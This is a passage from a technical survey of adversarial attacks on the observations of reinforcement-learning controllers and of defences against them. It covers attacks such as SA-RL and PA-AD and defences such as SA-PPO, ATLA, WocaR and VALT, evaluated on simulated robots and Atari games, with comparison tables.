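Smoothing raised the clean return in five of the six comparisons with plain PPO, but each row describes a single controller, and PPO results vary widely between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times, smoothing clearly raised the clean return only on Humanoid and lowered it by almost nothing on the other two robots. On Humanoid, SA-PPO was also less sensitive to training settings. Plain PPO reached only about 2,000 with settings from earlier work and about 5,000 after the team adjusted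 its learning rates, while SA-PPO did well with either. The team suggests that the penalty helps because Humanoid has so many inputs and is hard to train, but they did not isolate the cause. They also note that stronger smoothing, set by a larger κ, tightens the certified limits but lowers performance.

The DDPG experiments add a four-legged robot (Ant), an inverted pendulum and a small reaching arm (Reacher), whose returns are negative. Here a radius of 1 equals one standard deviation of the reading in normal operation. The team trained each controller 11 times and reported the one with the median attacked return. Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return under the five attacks.

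| Robot, radius | Plain DDPG | Attacked 50% | Attacked 100% | SA-DDPG, SGLD | SA-DDPG, convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 1,522 / 31 | 1,082 / −52 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,302 / 606 | 2,694 / 41 | 973 / 24 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| Pendulum, 0.3 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 39 | 1,000 / 82 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reacher, 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.2 / −25.8 | −5.7 / −27.4 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
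| Walker2d, 0.05 | 1,870 / 790 | 1,818 / 837 | 462 / 302 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

Smoothing raised the clean return on Ant and Walker2d and lowered it slightly on Hopper and Reacher. On the pendulum, the plain controller earned the full return of 1,000 under four of the five attacks, including RS+MAD, but only 92 under RS alone, so its weakness would have gone unnoticed without the RS-only test.

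Convex relaxation also gives a proven upper bound on how much an attack can change a DDPG controller's action at a single step. On Hopper, where each torque ranges from −1 to 1, this bound averages 0.05 with the smoothing penalty and 2.6 without it. The RS+MAD attack still cuts the smoothed controller's return from 3,128 to 1,202. Small errors accumulate through the closed loop, and the penalty applies equally to all visited states, whether or not a small error there would make the robot fall.

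## The same robots against attackers that learn

The attacks in the previous section choose one false reading at a time, guided by the change in the action or by a critic. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead trained attackers that try out whole sequences of false readings on the robot and learn from the results. The same team had developed SA-PPO, and they kept its radii of 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. They used 0.15 for the four-legged Ant, whose controller receives 111 numbers, and for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane and has 17 readings.

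### The strongest attack as a learning problem

As the previous section noted, the attacker of a fixed controller faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with false readings as actions and the controller's reward reversed. The controller becomes part of the system that the attacker steers, so a false reading ŝ in the true state s leads to s′ with probability

p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a)

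The attacker receives a large penalty for giving the controller a reading outside the allowed set B(s), so the best attacker never does. According to the optimal-adversary lemma, the best policy in this decision process is the strongest possible attack on that controller, provided the controller's action depends only on the current reading.

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore search for the attack:

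1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ to the allowed radius.
3. The controller acts on the clipped reading, and the robot moves to s′ and earns a reward r.
4. The program records s, Δ, −r and s′. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the attacker's network.

The attacker does not need the controller's gradients, so this is a black-box attack. Later papers call it SA-RL. PPO may not find the strongest attack, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks. They trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each controller and reported the controller's lowest return.

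Against undefended PPO controllers, the learned attacker was modestly more effective than Robust Sarsa (RS), the strongest earlier attack, on two robots. It reduced the return to 636 on Hopper, compared with 794 under RS, and to 1,086 on Walker2d, compared with 1,336. Under RS, Ant and HalfCheetah had more or less stopped moving, so their returns fell to 268 and 489, less than a tenth of their returns without an attack. The learned attacker made them run backwards, which lowered their returns to −872 and −660.

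A small grid world shows that a policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. The agent must reach a target while avoiding traps, and its policy is an exact table. The attacker may shift the agent's observed position by one cell. Without an attack, the agent reaches the target every time, but a learned attacker repeatedly steers it into a trap. A smoother network would not help, because the policy takes routes that are safe only if the agent knows exactly where it is.

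### Alternating training

If a learned attacker finds such weaknesses, a controller can train against one. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) starts with an untrained controller and an untrained attacker and repeats two updates:

1. Hold the attacker fixed. Run the controller on falsified readings, record the readings, actions and rewards, and update the controller with PPO.
2. Hold the controller fixed. Run the pair again, record the true states, changes and reversed rewards, and update the attacker with PPO.

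The controller's critic also has to learn from the falsified readings. Results were worse when Zhang and colleagues gave the training algorithm the true states instead. ATLA trained for 5 million simulation steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for plain PPO. On Ant, both methods trained for 10 million. Longer training did not make plain PPO more robust to strong attacks, so the extra steps alone do not explain ATLA's results.

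The table gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack, including RS and the learned attacker. "Memory" means the controller is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. "Smoothing" is the SA-PPO penalty on changes in the action.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
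| Critic attack during training | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Plain PPO, memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| ATLA, memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA, memory, smoothing | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

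In the previous section, PPO controllers trained under the critic attack could barely move. Those in the second row had the same kind of training but can walk. They are still less robust than plain PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, so training against a weak attack failed again, though less badly.

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, SA-PPO, which uses the smoothing penalty, has a higher attacked return than ATLA alone on all four robots, although they write that ATLA outperforms it on Hopper and Walker2d. On Ant, SA-PPO's attacked return is 2,511 and ATLA's is 33. Combining ATLA, memory and smoothing gives the highest attacked return on every robot. On Hopper, no weight on the smoothing penalty brought SA-PPO up to the level of the ATLA controller, and the largest weight cut the clean return to 1,436.

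Progress during training was uneven. The Walker2d controller with memory and smoothing scored 1,744 under the RS attack after 40% of its training, 739 after 60% and 3,239 at the end. On Hopper, the same type of controller peaked at 3,181 under that attack after 80% of training and then fell to 2,244. Two networks that keep adapting to each other don't necessarily improve steadily, and the result depends partly on when training stops.

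### What memory adds

A fixed attacker turns the controller's task into a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for acting on incomplete information. The controller never sees the state s, only a reading drawn with probability ν(ŝ|s), where ν is the attacker's policy. In such a process, the best action usually depends on earlier readings and actions as well as the current reading. (A controller that trains against a fixed adversary who pushes the robot doesn't have this problem, because it still sees the true state.)

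Suppose a joint angle reads 0.50 and the radius is 0.10, so the true angle lies between 0.40 and 0.60. One step earlier the reading was 0.15, which put the angle between 0.05 and 0.25. The controller knows that its own command has since added 0.20, so the angle must now lie between 0.25 and 0.45. Only the range from 0.40 to 0.45 fits both readings, a quarter of the range that the current reading allows alone. An attacker can prevent this narrowing by shifting both readings by the same amount. If the earlier reading had been 0.30, both readings would give the range from 0.40 to 0.60, and remembering the earlier one would not reduce the uncertainty.

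In the grid world, a solver for partially observable problems found a policy with eight internal memory states that earns almost the full reward under the same attack. Such solvers cannot handle the walking robots, so Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM instead. Memory helped little when the controller was trained without an attacker. The return of plain PPO with an LSTM still fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under attack. With ATLA training, memory raised the return under attack on all four robots, most clearly on Walker2d.

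A controller's memory also complicates the test, because the optimal-adversary lemma assumes a controller that uses only the current reading. If the controller has an LSTM, the best false reading also depends on the contents of its memory, so the attacker needs information about the past. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker an LSTM for these tests, but RS still did more damage than the learned attacker to the full ATLA controllers on Walker2d (3,239 against 3,663) and HalfCheetah (4,806 against 5,058). The strongest attack can't be weaker than RS, so the search clearly didn't find it in these two cases.

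### An attacker that picks the action first

An SA-RL attacker on Ant must choose 111 numbers at every step, although all of them take effect through only eight torques. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divided this task between two components. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a harmful action. An "actor", which does no learning, searches for the false reading that brings the controller closest to that action. They called the method PA-AD, short for policy adversarial actor director. For the walkers, each step runs as follows:

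1. The director sees the true state s and proposes a target action â.
2. The actor searches within the radius for the reading s̃ that minimises ‖π(s̃) − â‖, the distance between the controller's action and the target.
3. The controller acts on s̃, and the robot earns a reward r.
4. The director records s, â, −r and the next state, and updates its policy.

The director searches a space of eight dimensions for Ant, six for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and three for Hopper. The actor uses the network's gradients to find which readings mislead the network, so the director does not have to learn this. The attack therefore requires full access to the controller, which SA-RL does not need.

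Sun and colleagues proved that an attacker who divides the problem this way can still find the strongest attack. They treat an attack as a change to the controller's policy. Of the policies an attacker can produce within the radius, at least one of the worst lies on the outer boundary, as far from the original policy as its direction allows. The director therefore only has to search over directions, while the actor pushes as far as it can. The proof covers finite decision processes and an actor that solves its search exactly. For continuous torques, the evidence is experimental.

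PA-AD reduced the return of undefended controllers further than SA-RL did on Hopper (160 against 636), Walker2d (804 against 1,086) and Ant (−2,580 against −872), but not on HalfCheetah (−356 against −660). The switch from SA-RL to PA-AD lowered the returns of defended controllers more. On Walker2d, SA-PPO fell from 2,908 under SA-RL to 1,042 under PA-AD, and the full ATLA controller fell from 3,663 to 1,224. On Ant, SA-PPO fell from 2,511 to −1,296. The full ATLA controller, which had been the most robust on Ant, fell from 3,765 to 220 within a year of its publication, with the attack radius unchanged.

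PA-ATLA is alternating training with PA-AD as the attacker. It raised the return under PA-AD from ATLA's 220 to 2,986 on Ant, and from 2,576 to 3,840 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, however, the PA-ATLA controller earned 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the older SA-RL attack, less than the ATLA controller's 1,772. Sun and colleagues ranked the defences by their average return over five attacks, one of them random noise, which gives PA-ATLA 2,704 on Hopper. That average is a poor guide to how a controller would perform against an attacker who can choose the most effective method.

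### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Both alternating methods spend simulation steps on training an attacker. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, replaced the attacker with a second critic that estimates the controller's return under the worst attack. Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), depends on a set A(s), which contains every action that an attacker could make the controller take in state s by falsifying the reading within the radius. The worst-case value Q̲ of an action satisfies

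Q̲(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q̲(s′, a′) ]

This critic uses the worst action the attacker could cause, whereas an ordinary critic would use the controller's next action. The robot never has to carry out the worst action, so the critic can learn from steps the controller has already recorded.

We can check the equation on the three-state system from the previous section, where the attacker may show the policy any state. For the policy that takes A₂ in S₁ and A₁ elsewhere, A(s) therefore contains both actions in every state, and the equation gives a worst-case value of 0 in all three states. For the policy "always A₁", A(s) contains only A₁, and the values are 0, 100 and 100. These values match the attacked returns in the earlier table, and the equation gives them without a search for an attacker.

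A(s) is too hard to compute exactly for a neural network, but the interval bounds described earlier give a box of torques that contains it. The minimum over this larger set can't be higher than the minimum over A(s), so the exact solution of the equation would be a lower bound on the worst-case value. The trained critic isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, because a network approximates the solution and 50 steps of gradient descent approximate the minimum. Liang and colleagues also state in their list of settings that they computed the bounds for the PPO controllers with PGD, which can miss the worst reachable actions. That would make the estimate too optimistic.

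WocaR then adds the worst-case value, with an adjustable weight, to the PPO advantage in the controller's loss, so that training favors actions that remain good under later attacks. It also weights the loss's smoothing penalty by the importance of each state, measured by how much the value there depends on the action. The penalty is therefore largest where a wrong action would do the most harm, whereas SA-PPO weights all states equally.

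Under PA-AD, the WocaR controllers earned 2,579 on Hopper, 2,722 on Walker2d, 4,269 on HalfCheetah and 3,164 on Ant, more than the other defences in the comparison. The lead over PA-ATLA on Ant (3,164 against 2,986) is smaller than the spread between episodes. Training took 2.3 hours on Hopper, compared with 5.6 for ATLA and 5.2 for PA-ATLA on the same type of graphics card. On Ant it took 8.7 hours, compared with 12.8 and 12.3. (The paper's text gives 4 hours for Ant, which conflicts with its own table.)

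The controllers also move differently. The PA-ATLA controller for Walker2d hops on one leg, and Liang and colleagues suspect it has adapted too closely to one attacker. The WocaR controller lowers its body, which would plausibly help against many kinds of disturbance.

### Using recorded experience

All of these defences build on PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) keep old experience and learn from it repeatedly, so they need far fewer simulation steps. Alternating training is poorly suited to them because an attacker must learn how the current controller responds, and data from earlier versions no longer show that.

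Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoided the problem by using the fact that every reward the controller gains is a loss for the attacker. The attacker's value function is therefore the controller's with the sign reversed, and one critic can serve both. Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), also softens the attacker. Instead of always showing the worst reading, it draws a reading s̃ with a probability proportional to

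p(s̃|s) · exp(−V(s, s̃)/α)

Here p is uniform within the radius, and V(s, s̃) is the value of being in the true state s and acting on the reading s̃. A lower temperature α makes the attacker favor harmful readings more strongly. Suppose three readings lead to values of 100, 90 and 50. At α = 10 the attacker shows the most harmful one 98% of the time, and at α = 100 only 44% of the time. One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to produce these probabilities. Another, VALT-EPS, shows with a fixed probability the worst reading that PGD can find, and otherwise shows a random one.

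The VALT controllers trained for 1 million simulation steps on HalfCheetah and 3 million on Ant, while Nakanishi and colleagues trained their standard PPO controllers for 5 million and 10 million. These step counts don't measure computing time. The PGD search in VALT-EPS takes so much computation that random noise replaced the attacks while the method collected its experience.

They tested every controller with SA-RL and PA-AD, each trained once with PPO and once with SAC, and with four simpler attacks. The learned attackers were not always the strongest. PGD guided by the controller's own critic produced the lowest score of VALT-EPS on HalfCheetah, 4,647, and the lowest scores of both versions on Ant, so a critic trained to expect future attacks is evidently useful to an attacker too.

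### Scores under successive attacks

Nakanishi and colleagues also retrained the earlier defences, which gives a partly independent check on them. In the table, "at first" is the lowest return under the attacks that existed when the defence appeared. "Later" is the lowest return reported in later papers. Those papers appear to have tested the same controllers, because the clean returns match exactly. The last column comes from the retrained controllers. ATLA includes memory and smoothing, and the attack radius is 0.15 for both robots.

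| Robot | Defence | Training steps | Clean | At first | Later | Retrained: clean / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | None (PPO) | 10 million | 5,687 | 268 | −2,580 | 5,628 / −404 |
| | SA-PPO | 10 million (8.9 h) | 4,292 | 3,412 | −1,296 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| | ATLA | 10 million (12.8 h) | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| | PA-ATLA | 10 million (12.3 h) | 5,469 | 2,986 | – | 5,350 / 2,700 |
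| | WocaR | 7.5 million (8.7 h) | 5,596 | 3,164 | – | 5,501 / −637 |
| | VALT-SOFT | 3 million | 6,719 | 2,757 | – | – |
| | VALT-EPS | 3 million | 6,332 | 1,487 | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | None (PPO) | 2 million | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | 5,917 / −128 |
| | SA-PPO | 2 million | 3,632 | 3,283 | 2,512 | 5,613 / 2,839 |
| | ATLA | 5 million | 6,157 | 4,806 | 2,576 | 5,082 / 3,504 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5 million | 6,289 | 3,840 | – | 5,137 / 3,235 |
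| | WocaR | 2 million | 6,032 | 4,269 | – | 4,388 / 1,566 |
| | VALT-SOFT | 1 million | 5,881 | 3,584 | – | – |
| | VALT-EPS | 1 million | 6,027 | 4,647 | – | – |

Every original controller tested against a newer attack scored lower. Results for the retrained controllers were less consistent. On Ant, WocaR dropped from 3,164 to −637, while the smoothing penalty, the oldest defence in the table, rose from −1,296 to 3,196 and beat everything else, including VALT. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS had the highest return under attack.

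A stronger attack explains only part of WocaR's drop. The score of −637 came from PA-AD trained with SAC, which nobody had used when WocaR appeared. But PA-AD trained with PPO, the version Liang and colleagues had used, also reduced the retrained controller's score to 896, so the controller must have been different or the attack better tuned. The smoothing penalty's better results may come from memory, since Nakanishi and colleagues used LSTM controllers wherever the published code offered them. They also trained longer in several cases, including 20 million steps for ATLA on Ant. Two implementations of one defence can therefore differ as much as two different defences, which makes a ranking from any single paper unreliable.

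The papers also choose their controllers differently. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 controllers for each setting, ranked them by their lowest return under four simpler attacks, and ran the learned attack only on the median one, which may not be the median under the learned attack. Liang and colleagues picked one of medium performance out of 30. Nakanishi and colleagues also reported the median training run, but averaged over 20 episodes instead of 50. Reporting the median prevents a lucky run from setting the score, but about half of all training runs produce a worse controller, which matters to an engineer who has trained only one.

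### Whether the worst case is the right target

Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* that this kind of training is too pessimistic. A controller that prepares for the strongest attacker at every step may earn less return in episodes without an attack, which may be most of them.

The published scores show roughly how common attacks must be for a defence to be worthwhile. If a share q of episodes comes under the strongest known attack and the rest under none, a defence raises the average return when q exceeds c/(c + g), where c is the clean return it loses and g is the return it gains under attack. On HalfCheetah, the original SA-PPO controller loses 3,485 and gains 3,172, so it raises the average only if more than 52% of episodes are attacked. PA-ATLA loses 828 and gains 4,500, so its threshold is 16%. On Ant, PA-ATLA's threshold is 4%. The objection is therefore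 substantial for SA-PPO on HalfCheetah but very weak for PA-ATLA on Ant. The average return also understates the value of a defence when a single failure can destroy the robot.

The clean performance lost to a defence can be easier to see with a better base algorithm. On HalfCheetah, undefended SAC scores 10,985 without an attack and −51 under the strongest one. VALT-EPS scores 6,027 and 4,647, so it loses 45% of the clean return and has the higher average only if the strongest attack occurs in more than 51% of episodes. Compared with plain PPO, a clean return of about 6,000 would have looked like no loss. On Hopper, undefended SAC scores 3,199 without an attack and at least 2,979 under every attack tested, so a defence can add little.

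Too much pessimism can also disrupt training. VALT-SOFT failed to learn on Ant when it collected all its experience under attack. An even mixture of attacked and clean steps generally worked well. In WocaR, the weight on the worst-case value grows from zero during training, and a larger final weight raises the return under attack but lowers the return without one. The best final weight depends on how often the designer expects an attack, just as the choice of training radius depends on how large an attack the designer expects.

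## A simulated cheetah trained at different attack strengths

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each of their walking controllers at the same attack radius. An engineer rarely knows the radius of a real attack in advance, so it also matters how a controller performs at radii it wasn't trained on. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Schott, Gherbi and colleagues varied the training radius and tested each controller over a range of radii.

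They used HalfCheetah-v5, a version of the two-legged runner from the previous section, and started with a SAC controller that could already run. They then fine-tuned copies of it under attack for 30 million simulation steps, with three random seeds per setting, and tested each saved checkpoint on 20 episodes. For some copies, the attack radius was the same at every step. For others, it was drawn uniformly at random between zero and a maximum ε_max. For the rest, a learned critic chose the radius at each step.

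### An attack through the critic and the actor

The attack uses both of the networks that SAC trains: the controller itself, called the actor μ, and the critic q, which rates actions. It computes

x̂ = x − ε · g/‖g‖₂, with g = ∇ₓ q(x₀, μ(x)) and x₀ = x

The attacker computes the gradient g with the chain rule, multiplying how the critic's estimate changes with each torque by how each torque changes with each of the 17 readings. The result shows which change in the readings would lower the estimate fastest. The critic's input x₀ stays at the true reading because a false reading changes the robot's action but not its actual state.

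Dividing by ‖g‖₂ gives the change a Euclidean length of exactly ε. Radii in this norm are not comparable with the ℓ∞ radii of the previous two sections. For example, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 allows a change of 0.15 in each of the 17 readings, which has a Euclidean length of 0.15 × √17 ≈ 0.62.

### Training at one radius or at many

A controller trained at one fixed radius was robust near that radius but transferred poorly to much smaller or larger ones. Training at random radii widened the range over which a controller was robust. Schott and colleagues plot return against test radius and conclude that both kinds of training either overfit to the attack or reduce performance.

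Poor results at small radii seem odder than a controller's possible failure against a larger attack than it trained on, since the attacker can do less. The one-parameter controller from the opening section, whose gain k sets how much it relies on its sensor, shows how these poor results arise. If its training radius varies uniformly between 0 and 0.9, the mean of ε is 0.45 and the mean of ε² is 0.27. Putting these means into the earlier formula for the worst-case loss gives a best gain of k = 0.707. The table compares this controller with three trained at a fixed radius.

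| Training radius | Gain k | Clean loss | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 0.6 | Loss at 0.9 | Average, 0 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.360 | 0.810 | 0.270 |
| 0.6 | 0.357 | 0.138 | 0.189 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0.276 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Random, 0 to 0.9 | 0.707 | 0.029 | 0.090 | 0.333 | 0.620 | 0.257 |

The controller trained at 0.6 relies less on its sensor. Under an attack of 0.2, this adds more loss than the attack itself would, and the controller's loss is nearly five times that of the one trained at 0.2. Random training gives the lowest average loss but not the lowest loss at any of the three test radii. A neural network with 17 inputs can respond in more varied ways than a single gain, so the conflict between radii may be milder on HalfCheetah.

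Experiments on an Atari game provide independent evidence that training at a large radius can reduce performance. Li and colleagues compared two defended controllers on RoadRunner, their own CAR-DQN and the earlier RADIAL-DQN, at training radii that included 3/255 and 5/255. The larger radii markedly lowered RADIAL-DQN's score without an attack. CAR-DQN kept a higher score both without an attack and under attack at the training radius, so the performance lost at a given radius also depends on the training method. Li and colleagues claim robustness only at the radius used in training, and leave open whether training at a small radius can guarantee any robustness at a larger one.

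### The narrow bridge

A large radius can also stop a controller from learning at all. Schott and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, neighbouring positions lead to similar futures, so the agent can recover even if an attacker hides almost everything from it for a while. On the bridge, one wrong step ends the episode, so if the attacker can completely corrupt the agent's readings there, the agent will practically never get across, however long it trains. Its attempts then all earn much the same reward, which leaves reinforcement learning without the better and worse outcomes it needs to compare.

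How strong the attacks near the bridge should be depends on whether the agent has another route. If a detour is only slightly worse, strong attacks are useful because they teach the agent to avoid the bridge. If the bridge is the only route, attacks there must be weak enough for the agent to recover. No fixed attack radius suits the whole map, because a radius that is safe on the bridge hardly disturbs the agent anywhere else.

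Other methods restrain the attacker regardless of where the agent is. Schott and colleagues describe three of them. SC-RARL (2018) penalises the attacker for large disturbances, and TC-RMDP (2024) limits how quickly a disturbance to the physics may change. A2P-SAC (2024) strengthens the attacks while the controller is doing well and weakens them when training becomes unstable. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* attacks only a fraction of the readings in each training batch. It also selects the final controller by performance under attack, so the strength of that attack affects which checkpoint an engineer would deploy.

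### Keeping part of the return within reach

Schott and colleagues limit the attack by the return it leaves attainable. For a state s and an action a, let Q_clean be the best return attainable without an attack and Q_worst the best attainable against the strongest attack within ε_max. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a controller that has adapted to it can still obtain

Q_attacked(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

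If the clean value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave a value of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 achievable. At α = 0 the condition allows every attack within ε_max, and at α = 1 it allows only attacks that do no lasting harm.

The value of α also affects which route the controller learns to prefer. Suppose the bridge is worth 100 without an attack and 20 in the worst case, while the detour is worth 90 and 40. If α is 0.6 and the attacks push both values down to their thresholds, the bridge is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 and the detour 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70, so the controller takes the detour. In general, it prefers the safer route when that route's advantage in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage without an attack. That factor is 0.43 at α = 0.3, 1 at α = 0.5 and 1.5 at α = 0.6.

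The designer still has to choose ε_max carefully. If it is so large that the worst attack removes all reward on either route, the thresholds become 60 for the bridge and 54 for the detour, and the controller returns to the bridge. Schott and colleagues prove more generally that when the worst attack reduces every state and action to the same minimum value, the strongest reward-preserving attack only rescales the rewards, so the best clean policy remains the best policy under attack. A controller can then learn to recover from disturbances along its usual route, but training doesn't reward it for switching to a safer one.

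In their grid-world calculation, the attacker changes where the agent's moves lead, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and certain cells end the episode with −1. Without the preservation condition, standard worst-case planning with a large radius made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, it reached the goal. Even with the exact tables and known dynamics used here, the procedure for adjusting the radii is only expected to settle on a locally stable solution.

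### How a critic chooses the radius

For HalfCheetah nobody can compute the best attainable returns, so Schott and colleagues measure them with a reference controller. This is a copy whose parameters follow those of the controller in training with a delay. They train two further critics on the recorded steps. The static critic estimates the reference controller's return when the radius stays the same for the rest of the episode. The dynamic critic estimates it when the attacker uses a given radius now and reward-preserving radii afterwards. Each training step then runs as follows:

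1. The static critic supplies the clean value (radius zero) and the worst-case value (radius ε_max), and α fixes the threshold between them.
2. The dynamic critic rates 40 candidate radii, starting at ε_max and shrinking by a quarter each time.
3. The program takes the largest candidate whose estimated return meets the threshold. Call it ε*.
4. It draws the actual radius from an exponential distribution that exceeds ε* with a small, preset probability p, and cuts off anything above ε_max.
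5. The attack finds its direction from the reference networks, and the controller in training acts on the false reading.

Suppose the clean value is 100 and the worst-case value is 20 on both open ground and the bridge, so the threshold is 68. On open ground, a single attack at full radius might leave an estimated return of 74, which is above the threshold, so ε* equals ε_max. On the bridge, the estimates for the first four candidates might be 31, 48, 61 and 70. Only the fourth is above the threshold, so ε* is 0.75³, or 42%, of ε_max.

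Step 4 trains the critics on the whole range of radii, because their estimates would otherwise be unreliable. It also makes the attacks milder than α suggests. If p were 5%, the average radius would be about a third of ε*. A setting of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the controller kept 60% of the gap during training. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks are milder and suggest lowering α to compensate.

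After a batch of steps, SAC updates the controller, and the program updates both critics. Because the controller in training collected the data but the critics describe the reference controller, the program weights each step by the probability of the recorded action under the reference controller divided by its probability under the current one. The critic updates have to continue throughout training because the controller reaches new states as it improves, and the critics' errors in those states can drive the radius to zero or to ε_max at every step. If the radius stays at zero, the controller loses the robustness it has acquired, and if it stays at ε_max, the controller can even lose the ability to run.

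### What the adaptive radius achieved

Schott and colleagues first confirmed that lowering α increased the average attack radius and reduced the return, as intended. In the fine-tuning runs, values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 gave the best compromise. The controller trained at 0.6 achieved higher returns under attack over a wide range of radii than those trained at fixed or random radii, and it kept more of its clean performance. Some controllers trained at a single radius still did slightly better at particular test strengths, consistent with the table for the one-parameter controller. Training at a fixed radius may therefore work as well when the engineer knows the attack radius in advance.

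It is less clear that choosing the radius state by state produced the gain. The exponential distribution favours small radii, whereas the uniform one weights all radii equally, so the adaptive controllers may have kept their clean performance partly because they trained against weaker attacks. Comparing them with controllers trained on the same radii, shuffled across states, would distinguish the two explanations.

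HalfCheetah is also an awkward test of the idea because its episodes run to full length even if the robot lands on its back. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, much as the bridge episode does, so they have more moments at which one false reading can decide the outcome. All the fine-tuning runs used HalfCheetah and attacked only its observations. The theory and the published algorithms also cover attacks on the physics, but Schott and colleagues leave those experiments to later work. Their paper is a preprint marked as preliminary, and it is unfinished in places. It refers to a supporting experiment in "Section XX", and its rule for adjusting the radius in the grid world gives the same downward step whether the attack is too strong or too weak.

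The tests relied on gradient attacks, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning would be a stronger test. The gradient attack has a particular weakness against SAC, because a well-trained actor already chooses actions close to the peak of its critic, where the critic's estimate barely changes with the action. The gradient there can be tiny and its direction unreliable, but dividing by ‖g‖₂ still scales it to the full radius. Several smaller steps from a random starting point could find worse readings, so each controller's true worst case may be well below its robustness curve.

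A certified bound would not depend on the tester's choice of attack. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) works with policy smoothing in a different sense from the penalty used in SA-PPO: the controller acts on readings with random noise added. The attacker has one budget b for the whole episode,

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ b

where δₜ is the change to the reading at step t. For each level of return, the method computes a lower limit on the probability that the controller still reaches that level under any attack within the budget. Adding up these limits over all levels gives a certified lower bound on the average return. Over 1,000 steps, an attacker can spend the budget evenly, at a radius of b/31.6 per step, or save all of it for a single reading on the bridge. The bound covers both, so the tester does not have to guess which moments matter most. It says nothing, however, about an attacker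 who can use the radius b at every step, and that is the kind of attacker the HalfCheetah controllers faced.

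## Game-playing controllers that see pixels

A controller that plays an Atari game receives the screen as an image and chooses one of a few joystick actions. An attacker can change thousands of pixels, compared with at most 376 readings for the walking robots. But a small shift in the network's output has no effect unless it changes the chosen action.

The usual controller in these experiments is a deep Q-network (DQN). For every action a it computes a value Q(s, a), an estimate of the discounted return if the controller takes a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The controller takes the action with the highest value. Training minimises the average of

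[r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

over recorded steps (s, a, r, s′), which the algorithm draws from a store of past experience called the replay buffer.

Most of the papers use the same four games. In Pong, a form of table tennis, the score runs from −21 to +21. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and a plain DQN makes about 34 crossings. A plain DQN scores about 1,300 in BankHeist, a getaway by car, and about 43,000 in RoadRunner, a chase.

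### Retraining on attacked frames

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked controllers for four Atari games and found all of them vulnerable. DQNs seemed more vulnerable than controllers from TRPO and A3C, two algorithms that train the policy directly.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, studied an A3C controller for Pong. Uniform random noise hardly affected its play at amplitudes up to 0.02 and did severe damage from 0.05, whereas FGSM succeeded at far lower amplitudes (0.001 and 0.005). The attack also worked when limited to frames where the controller's value estimate was high, and a point therefore near. This altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode.

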